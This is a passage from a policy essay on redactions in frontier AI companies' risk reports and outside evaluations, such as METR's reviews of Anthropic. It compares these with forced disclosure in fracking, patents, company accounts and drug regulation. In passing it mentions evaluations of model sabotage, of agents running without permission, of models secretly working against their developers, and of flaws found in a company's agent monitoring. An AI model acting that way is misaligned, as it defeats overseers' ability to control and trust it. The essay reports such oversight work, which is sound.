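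Any count of redactions has a serious weakness, because it covers what a company wrote and then removed but misses whatever the company never wrote. The clearest case is the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet Anthropic's argument in it relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see: its own tests of research ability, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

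METR criticised, among other things, the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Sample size matters a great deal when the aim is to rule something out. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do their job, and all 20 answer no. If 14 per cent of all employees would say yes, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of that result, so the survey can't exclude a figure that high. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of the group's own announcement, says METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers that spring about their use of AI at work. A survey's size, wording and results reveal almost nothing about how to train a model, so publishing them in full would give competitors very little help.

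### Four companies and almost no important cuts

METR extended its reviews beyond Anthropic in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside a company might start running without the company's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning, and examine private evidence about how well the companies could control their agents.

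METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

That result is the best available evidence that the pattern in Anthropic's sabotage reports is not unique to Anthropic. It also makes sense given what METR needed to know. To judge whether an agent could run out of control, METR looked at such agents' abilities, their possible motives, and whether anyone would stop them. This required information about monitoring systems, permissions and observed misbehaviour, which a competitor can't use to train a better model. Disclosing that information could embarrass a company or help an attacker evade its monitors, but the four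 companies evidently found ways to describe it at a safe level of detail.

However, METR's statement covers only the evidence it saw. A company worried about a subject could have declined to share evidence on it, and since the four had volunteered, they were probably among the more confident developers.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines only how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. METR's staff were embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company with access close to an employee's. From August 12 to October 29, they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR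 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The estimate starts from the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

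Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration never happened.

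METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

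Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

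METR wrote that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is especially uncomfortable because much of the hidden evidence, as METR also acknowledged, had several plausible interpretations, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to read it. Additional readers are more useful when evidence is ambiguous, because they might notice something that the first one missed.

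Anthropic did let METR include unreleased Anthropic models in the published chart of index scores, which a company obsessed with hiding its lead would not have allowed. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these points make the acceleration visible, because the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump followed by the old rate of progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic revealed a good deal about its capability lead over rivals while hiding the measurements that might explain how it gained that lead. Mowshowitz also suspected that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case was stronger.

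### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which described the speed of research differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wordings. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

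Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in 6.1 months, about three days longer than at exactly twice the rate. But someone who read only that the factor was below 2 might reasonably have imagined 1.3, at which the same progress takes more than nine months.

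The wording mattered because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR judged that the models had crossed it, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

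Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the difference between the two versions. Knowing that Anthropic's estimate was 1.97, or that the company was unsure which side of 2 it was on, wouldn't help a rival build anything. Fear of alarming competitors into moving faster, as a close leader can do in the race models, probably doesn't explain it either. In November Anthropic let METR publish "around twice the rate" and broadly agreed with it, so the company can't have thought the figure very dangerous for rivals to know. Two more ordinary explanations fit better. A company has reason to avoid admitting that it may have crossed a line it drew itself, and a drafter trying to be brief may simply have dropped the doubts. Neither reason would pass METR's test of justification.

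### Why Anthropic cut so much more on one subject

The table sets the reviews side by side.

| Document | Risk it covers | What the companies cut | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Sabotage by the model | Details of data, training and differences between models | Reasonable, though the effective-compute estimate and the details separating two models were material |
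| Automated-research section, February 2026 | AI speeding up AI research | Nothing marked, but the main evidence was private | Report did not support its conclusion |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Sabotage by the model | Five passages | Little influence on conclusions |
| Report on four companies, early 2026 | Agents running without permission | Almost nothing important | No complaint in its summary |
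| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | AI speeding up AI research | Most of the most informative evidence | Readers must rely on METR more than is ideal |

One explanation is that evidence about how to build a model overlaps little with evidence about sabotage but almost entirely with evidence about automated research. Suppose a developer triples its computing power in one year and its effective compute grows sixfold. Better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of two. The next year it triples its computing power again, but effective compute grows twelvefold, so better methods supplied a factor of four. That is two doublings instead of one, so progress in methods was twice as fast.

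An assessor needs those figures to find out whether AI is speeding up research. The warning sign for this risk is that something works unusually well, which is also what a rival most wants to know. A competitor whose own methods improved only twofold in the second year would learn from the figures that another factor of two was possible. If they were broken down by stage of training, it would also learn where to look. METR saw figures of this kind. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each domain, and forecasts for a future model.

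The October 2025 review supports this explanation. One of the few things Anthropic removed from that report that mattered to METR's assessment was an estimate of effective compute. The same kind of number was both commercially valuable and important for judging risk a year earlier, in a report about a different danger. The February 2026 section also supports the explanation, since Anthropic left its main evidence on research speed out of that document altogether.

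But other things changed between the early reviews and the November one. Anthropic wrote the sabotage reports itself for publication, so it had already left out much of what it would not release. In November METR was writing about raw internal data, and a company will naturally cut more from an outsider's account of its files than from its own. Anthropic's lead may also have become more valuable by then. Five documents are too few to separate these causes, particularly when four of them cover only Anthropic. All five also come from METR, and other reviewers may have different standards.

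The explanation also leaves out an episode that did not involve redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's stay, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then. The percentage alone would help a rival very little. If a company disclosed that it used 10 per cent of its computing power for safety, a competitor that already knew the total could work out how much went to everything else, but one that didn't would learn only something about the company's priorities. The public has a strong interest in those priorities, and people could easily hold a published split against a company that had promised to put safety first.

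OpenAI has since released data which suggests that a developer can publish some measure of its underlying progress without expecting to lose its position. In late November it published the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 4. The curve shows how quickly pretraining is improving, but not how the company improved it. OpenAI chose what to release and may have gained from looking open, so the release doesn't prove that Anthropic's redacted figures would have been harmless to publish.

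### The terms on which reviewers get in

All this evidence exists because companies invited reviewers and agreed on what the reviewers could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) acknowledges that the company can't share all its safety information publicly, because some would help malicious actors and some, like compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

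For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's own transparency policy limited that right by allowing it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This modest protection is valuable because a company that removes evidence cannot pretend the evidence was unimportant, and readers know how much they are relying on the reviewer.

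METR took no payment for the work, but it did use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Such conflicts will be common, because frontier developers want to hire the people who are able to judge their research.

The harder problem is that outside reviewers depend on companies for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The record so far is encouraging. In May METR published its opinion that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and in August Anthropic let METR staff in for eleven weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have also published vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and OpenAI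 has since signed a new agreement with METR. But a company badly hurt by criticism could decline to invite a reviewer back, and no outsider could prove why.

Companies also choose which outside reviewers test their models. In September, a few weeks after METR had begun its work, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

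On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements on somewhat different terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could work secretly against their developers, and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

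The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report it only if the logs show the gap or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also prevents the most candid source inside a company, a worried employee, from reaching the public through the evaluator without the employer's consent.

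The scope is narrower than "embedded" suggests. For its first assessment of misaligned behaviour, METR will look only at OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz considers the four credible choices and credits OpenAI for signing them voluntarily, but says the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give evaluators an employee's level of access. Some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

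### Whether someone else may read the evidence

In September, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that confidential review can't do the job many people now expect of it. The terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply settled methods, but there are none for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. A financial auditor can examine a company's books in private because accounting rules are public and every competent auditor applies much the same ones. Reviewers of AI risk are still working out their rules, and other researchers can't criticise or improve those rules without seeing the evidence.

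This objection applies more strongly to the November redactions than to the earlier ones. In earlier cases such as Opus 4.6, the hidden passages had little influence on the reviewer, so other researchers lost little by not seeing them. The evidence hidden in November was both decisive and ambiguous, and seeing it could have helped other researchers learn how to measure what was being assessed. Cotra's argument goes against the apparent interest of her own organisation, which benefits from being one of the few groups given inside access.

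Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies most directly to publication, and it is a much weaker reason to withhold information from a confidential reader who doesn't build AI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, tested this on November 27 by writing to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who runs the company's UK and Ireland operations, refused on December 4, saying the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

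Byrne (2026), the committee chair, replied the same day, recognising the case for keeping the material out of print but arguing that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne set Anthropic a deadline of December 11. Anthropic would lose lead time from such a reading only if the material leaked. That is a real risk, because politicians and their staff have less practice than engineers at keeping technical secrets and no stake in the company's success. But members of Parliament seldom leave to join a competitor, as engineers who know a company's secrets often do. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, has proposed that the US Congress go further and subpoena the company. Mowshowitz endorsed the proposal but accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all.

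## Forced disclosure in other industries

No law has yet made a frontier AI developer publish its training methods in detail, so nobody can observe how rivals would use them. But governments have forced companies in older industries to publish recipes, inventions and accounts, often over objections much like those AI developers now raise. Economists have measured how competitors responded.

| Rule | What companies had to reveal | Nearest item in an AI developer's documents |
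|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2012: drillers post their fracturing fluids online | A recipe | Data mix and training settings |
| United States, 2000: the patent office publishes applications after 18 months | A method | A new training method or grader |
| European Union: limited companies above a certain size publish full accounts | Sales, costs and profit | Development costs, usage figures, capability margins |
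| Chemical and drug rules: regulators check claims of secrecy | Ingredients and test results, with some passages withheld | A redacted system card or risk report |

### Recipes for shale gas

Drillers extract gas from shale by hydraulic fracturing, pumping water, sand and a small amount of chemicals underground at high pressure to crack the rock. The choice of chemicals can greatly affect how much gas a well produces. Some of the chemicals are toxic, and people living near the wells worried about their water, so in 2010 American states began requiring drillers to disclose what they used. The industry replied that its mixtures were trade secrets.

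Fetter, Steck and colleagues tested that reply in Pennsylvania in *Learning by Viewing?* (2018). From February 2011, drillers there had to report their chemicals to the state, but competitors had little access to the reports. A visitor had to book weeks ahead and could see about 25 paper files a day. From April 2012, drillers had to post the information on FracFocus, a public website. The researchers obtained the earlier reports, partly through records requests, and had them typed up, which took 1,800 hours. This let them compare recipes that rivals could see with recipes that rivals couldn't.

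They measured how alike the recipes were for 11.8 million pairs of wells. If A is the share of the first well's chemicals, by concentration, that also appear in the second well, and B is the same share the other way round, then

similarity = AB / (A + B − AB)

With A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, the similarity is 0.44. Two wells with the same ingredients score 1.

Pairs of wells drilled by different companies scored 0.195 lower on similarity than pairs drilled by the same company, after the researchers controlled for differences between companies and years. The gap shrank by 0.009, about 5 per cent, when the earlier recipe was public. Hiring the same fracturing contractor raised the similarity of two companies' wells by much more, 0.101. Among wells with a known contractor, two companies' recipes were slightly less alike when the earlier one was public. Most drillers therefore copied little from the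 website. Contractors were already carrying recipes between companies, much as engineers and outside testers carry methods between AI developers.

Some careful copiers seem to have done well, though. In an unfinished revision of the study, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) scored each well on how closely its recipe resembled the recent public recipes of the most productive operators. They estimated that an otherwise average well drilled by Hunt would produce 403 thousand cubic feet of gas per foot in its first six months with a score at the 25th percentile and 520 thousand with a score at the 75th, a gain of 29 per cent. The estimated gain from the same change in the amount of fluid pumped was 16 per cent. Resembling the operators' hidden recipes made no measurable difference, and copying recent wells worked better than copying old ones.

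This result is puzzling, because a good recipe should work whether or not the driller read it on a website. Fetter and colleagues suggest that drillers could also see from the public record where a recipe had worked. Copying helped only when the earlier well was public and in the same part of the state, where the shale is similar. The draft lacks the table behind this finding, and Fetter and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. If they are right, a recipe is more useful to a rival who knows its context. Google made a similar point about AI when it objected to publishing its training compute alongside its parameter count.

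To see whether copying harmed the copied companies, the researchers tracked how often those companies experimented. They counted a well as an experiment if its mixture differed from the common types among the previous 1,000 wells. Experiments fell from 6.6 per cent of wells before April 2012 to 3.8 per cent afterwards. Among the most productive quarter of operators, the share fell from 15 per cent to 5.7 per cent, according to the 2018 version. Over the same period, the share of other companies' later wells that followed one of those operators' experiments rose from 0.19 per cent to 1.23 per cent.

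Experiments fell more among top operators, as one would expect if innovators lost their reward, but the evidence is thin. Top operators ran only 16 experiments in the earlier period, which lasted seven months. The extra fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the gas price and the pace of drilling. A young industry would experiment less anyway as it learned what worked.

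An industry as a whole can gain a great deal from shared information. *Industry Dynamics with Social Learning* (Steck, 2022) models fracturing in North Dakota, where companies learned partly from detailed data published by regulators. The learning raised expected profit by 40 per cent, other things being equal. The model also predicts that when uncertainty is high enough, companies hold back and let others experiment first.

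A fracturing recipe resembles the data mix and training settings in a full technical report, which today's system cards leave out. Publishing these details could harm an AI developer more than publishing a recipe harms a driller. Gas companies sell the same product at a market price, so a driller that copies a neighbour's recipe takes hardly any customers from it, while AI companies compete for the same customers. Drillers can copy more easily, however, because each well is a chance to try another company's mixture. The study covered 4,862 wells, whereas a frontier developer carries out only a few very large training runs.

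### Patents and the 18-month rule

Drillers don't patent their fluids, and Fetter and colleagues cite a survey in which managers of petroleum laboratories judged secrecy effective for 57 per cent of their process innovations and patents for 37 per cent. A company with a patent must publish its invention but can stop others from using it for a limited time, so patents show the effects of disclosure when the law also protects the company that discloses.

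The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

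*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested that prediction on 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a twin, an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Since the 1970s, that office had published applications after 18 months, so the new law affected only the American twin. If interest in a technology rose for some other reason, both twins should have attracted more attention, so the researchers could attribute any extra change in attention to the American twin to the law.

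After the law took effect, later patents cited the American twins 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Companies did not cite their own patents significantly more, which suggests that earlier disclosure caused the increase, since they already knew about those patents. Inventors abandoned fewer applications, and very similar inventions became rarer, probably because inventors could see earlier that someone else had already made them. Less duplication would also benefit AI, where several companies may be paying for the same failed experiment.

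The law did not seem to discourage research either. Companies whose patents became public about 16 months sooner, relative to others, increased their research spending by 4 per cent. Hegde and colleagues compare this with the effect of raising the American tax credit for research by between 6 and 16 percentage points. (In the published version (2023), they put the average acceleration at about a year and a half, a little less than the two years in their working paper.)

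However, a citation doesn't show that the earlier inventor lost any business. The European office had already published the same inventions, so a determined competitor could have read them there. Much of the effect therefore probably came from people who were not searching very hard. Frontier AI developers watch one another closely, so making information easier to find would probably affect them less than revealing something new.

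Averages also combine what a company loses by disclosing with what it gains by reading its rivals' disclosures. *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) separates these two effects of the same law, and finds that innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more and fell at companies whose own disclosures reached competitors. An earlier thesis, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019), describes the loss as one of lead time and competitive advantage, and the gain as lower uncertainty or greater efficiency.

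Their distinction matters for AI because a law that binds every competitor lets each company learn from the others' disclosures, while a company that publishes alone gets nothing in return. Developers near the front would still reveal more than they learned, so they can fairly object to such a law even if it would help the industry as a whole. They could also object that an American law would not bind Chinese companies, although several of those publish technical reports anyway.

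How much a rival learns also depends on the quality of the disclosure. American patent examiners differ in how strictly they enforce the requirement to describe inventions properly, and applicants don't choose their examiners. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, found that patents granted by lenient examiners had significantly poorer descriptions and led to significantly less follow-on innovation. Vague disclosures protect inventors, just as the broad summaries of training data posted under California law protect AI developers.

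The patent evidence is most misleading for AI where the protections for inventors and AI developers differ. An inventor whose application became public could later claim royalties for use of the invention before the patent was granted, and an inventor who sought no foreign patents could opt out of early publication. Hegde and colleagues found that the law increased citations most in fields where more applicants opted out, so information spread most where inventors had valued secrecy most. An AI developer that published an unpatented training method could not stop anyone from using it. Even with a patent, it would struggle to prove infringement, because rivals train their models in private.

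Delaying disclosure, however, lowers its cost, because AI methods go out of date quickly. In the earlier illustration, the cost of publishing a new training method fell from $200 million to $12.5 million after a year. After 18 months, the delay in patent law, it would be about $3 million.

### Company accounts and hidden niches

Company accounts don't reveal how a company makes its products, so researchers can use them to study whether revealing how well a company is doing is enough to hurt it. In the European Union, limited companies must publish their accounts, but countries can exempt smaller private companies from most of the detail. An exempt company can typically publish an abridged balance sheet and keep its sales and profit private.

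*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, revised 2025) compares innovation between industries and countries, using a confidential survey of companies in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. Each country sets its own size limits for deciding which companies must report. A limit based on assets catches more companies in an industry that needs expensive machinery than in one that doesn't. The researchers built a standard distribution of company sizes for each industry across Europe and calculated what share of those companies would have to report under each country's limits, so that a country's unusual mix of large and small companies would not distort the comparison.

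When an additional 10 per cent of an industry's companies had to report, the share of companies that innovated was 5 per cent lower, for example 38 in 100 instead of 40. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall.

Those last two findings are consistent if large companies made up the difference. Suppose nine small companies spend €1 million each on innovation and one large company spends €20 million. If the small ones cut their spending by 20 per cent and the large one raises its spending by 9 per cent, the total stays at €29 million, although nine of the ten companies are spending less. Breuer and colleagues found that innovation did move from smaller companies to larger ones. The companies forced to report innovated less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers innovated more.

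Germany provided a second test because it had the same rules but did not enforce them until 2007, when pressure from the EU led to a reform. The reform applied only to companies with limited liability, so it affected some local markets more than others. In the most affected markets, fewer companies innovated, and this time total spending fell too. The decline was concentrated in small niches with only one or two companies, and those companies also filed fewer patents. Publishing their accounts probably showed larger competitors that the niche was profitable.

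The study best supports the view that revealing a result can harm a company even when rivals learn nothing about how to achieve it. The closest equivalents in an AI developer's documents are figures on costs and on how people use each product. A small developer that had found a profitable use for its model without rivals noticing would have good reason to withhold those figures. Capability margins are a weaker match, because frontier developers are large and their rivals already know the market is valuable.

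The researchers are unsure why activity moved towards larger companies. Europe's largest companies always have to report, so the study mostly measures the effect of requiring smaller ones to report too. A rule that imposed new duties only on the largest AI developers, as California's does, might shift activity the other way. The researchers also warn that companies may cite competitive harm to hide other reasons for opposing disclosure. One would expect this from the threshold model, in which a company gains if others overestimate how much disclosure would harm it.

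### Secrecy claims that someone checks

Disclosure rules usually allow exceptions, and much depends on who decides whether a company qualifies. Drillers could withhold an ingredient by claiming it as a trade secret, so the recipes competitors read on FracFocus were not always complete. In March 2014, Wyoming's Supreme Court ruled against Halliburton, one of the largest fracturing contractors, and said trade secrets should be defined very narrowly, according to High Country News' *The latest changes afoot for oil and gas trade secrets laws*. SEJ's *Wyoming Supreme Court Doubts 'Trade Secret' Loophole on Fracking Disclosure* (2014) reports that the court required drillers and regulators to justify any secrecy. A federal judge later applied similar reasoning when xAI failed to say which of its secrets a California law would expose.

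The next month, according to High Country News, Baker Hughes, a supplier in the same business, broke with the rest of the industry and announced plans for full disclosure. It may have wanted the goodwill, but it almost certainly did not believe that publishing its ingredients would ruin the company.

Many of the remaining secrets were probably valuable. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, studied 47,500 wells fractured between 2014 and 2018 in seven states where companies had to justify their secrecy claims to a regulator. About 56 per cent of the wells contained at least one secret ingredient, but on average only 5 per cent of a well's ingredients were secret. Wells with a secret ingredient were more productive on average, and the researchers found no sign that companies were using secrecy to hide toxic chemicals.

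The number of claims also depended on the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of May 2016 let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. The share of wells using a secret ingredient rose from 45 per cent before the act to 77 per cent after it. To separate the law's effect from the general trend, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite compared three states that had protected secrets poorly with four that had protected them better. They attribute a rise of 22 percentage points in the states with poor protection to the law. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only seven states, and the three with poor protection had only 11 per cent of the wells.

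One explanation is that companies felt safer using secret ingredients once the penalties for theft were higher. Their use of secret ingredients increased more where departing employees could more easily join a competitor, and where a contractor did less business with its customer and so had less reason to trust it. AI developers face the same risks from staff and partners. If they mainly fear that people will leave and take their methods with them, better protection against theft would help them more than cutting paragraphs from a safety report.

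Regulators can also collect information without sharing it with competitors. Fetter and colleagues note that telling a competent regulator which fracturing chemicals are used could achieve many of the benefits of publishing them. Pennsylvania effectively had this arrangement for 14 months, but only because its paper files were so hard to reach. However, people living near a well need to know which chemicals to test their water for, and emergency crews need to know what has spilled. Publication may also change how companies behave. Earlier work by Fetter, which the paper cites, found that similar laws caused drillers to use fewer toxic chemicals.

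Drug regulation is closer to AI safety reporting, because the documents describe how a product was tested rather than how to make it. The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug, including how they ran their trials, who took part and what side effects participants suffered. Companies may propose redacting passages they consider commercially confidential, but the agency decides whether to accept the redactions. A competitor might learn from a report how to design its own trial, as an AI developer might learn from a rival's evaluation design. But patents and other exclusive rights usually keep copies of a new drug off the market for years, so its maker can publish more safely than an AI company can.

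American chemical law generally doesn't let companies keep health and safety studies confidential, but it protects details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. The same distinction would work for most of a system card, because the results of a jailbreak test or a weapons exercise don't reveal how the developer trained the model. It would be much harder to apply to Anthropic's evidence on the speed of its own research, where the two types of information overlap.
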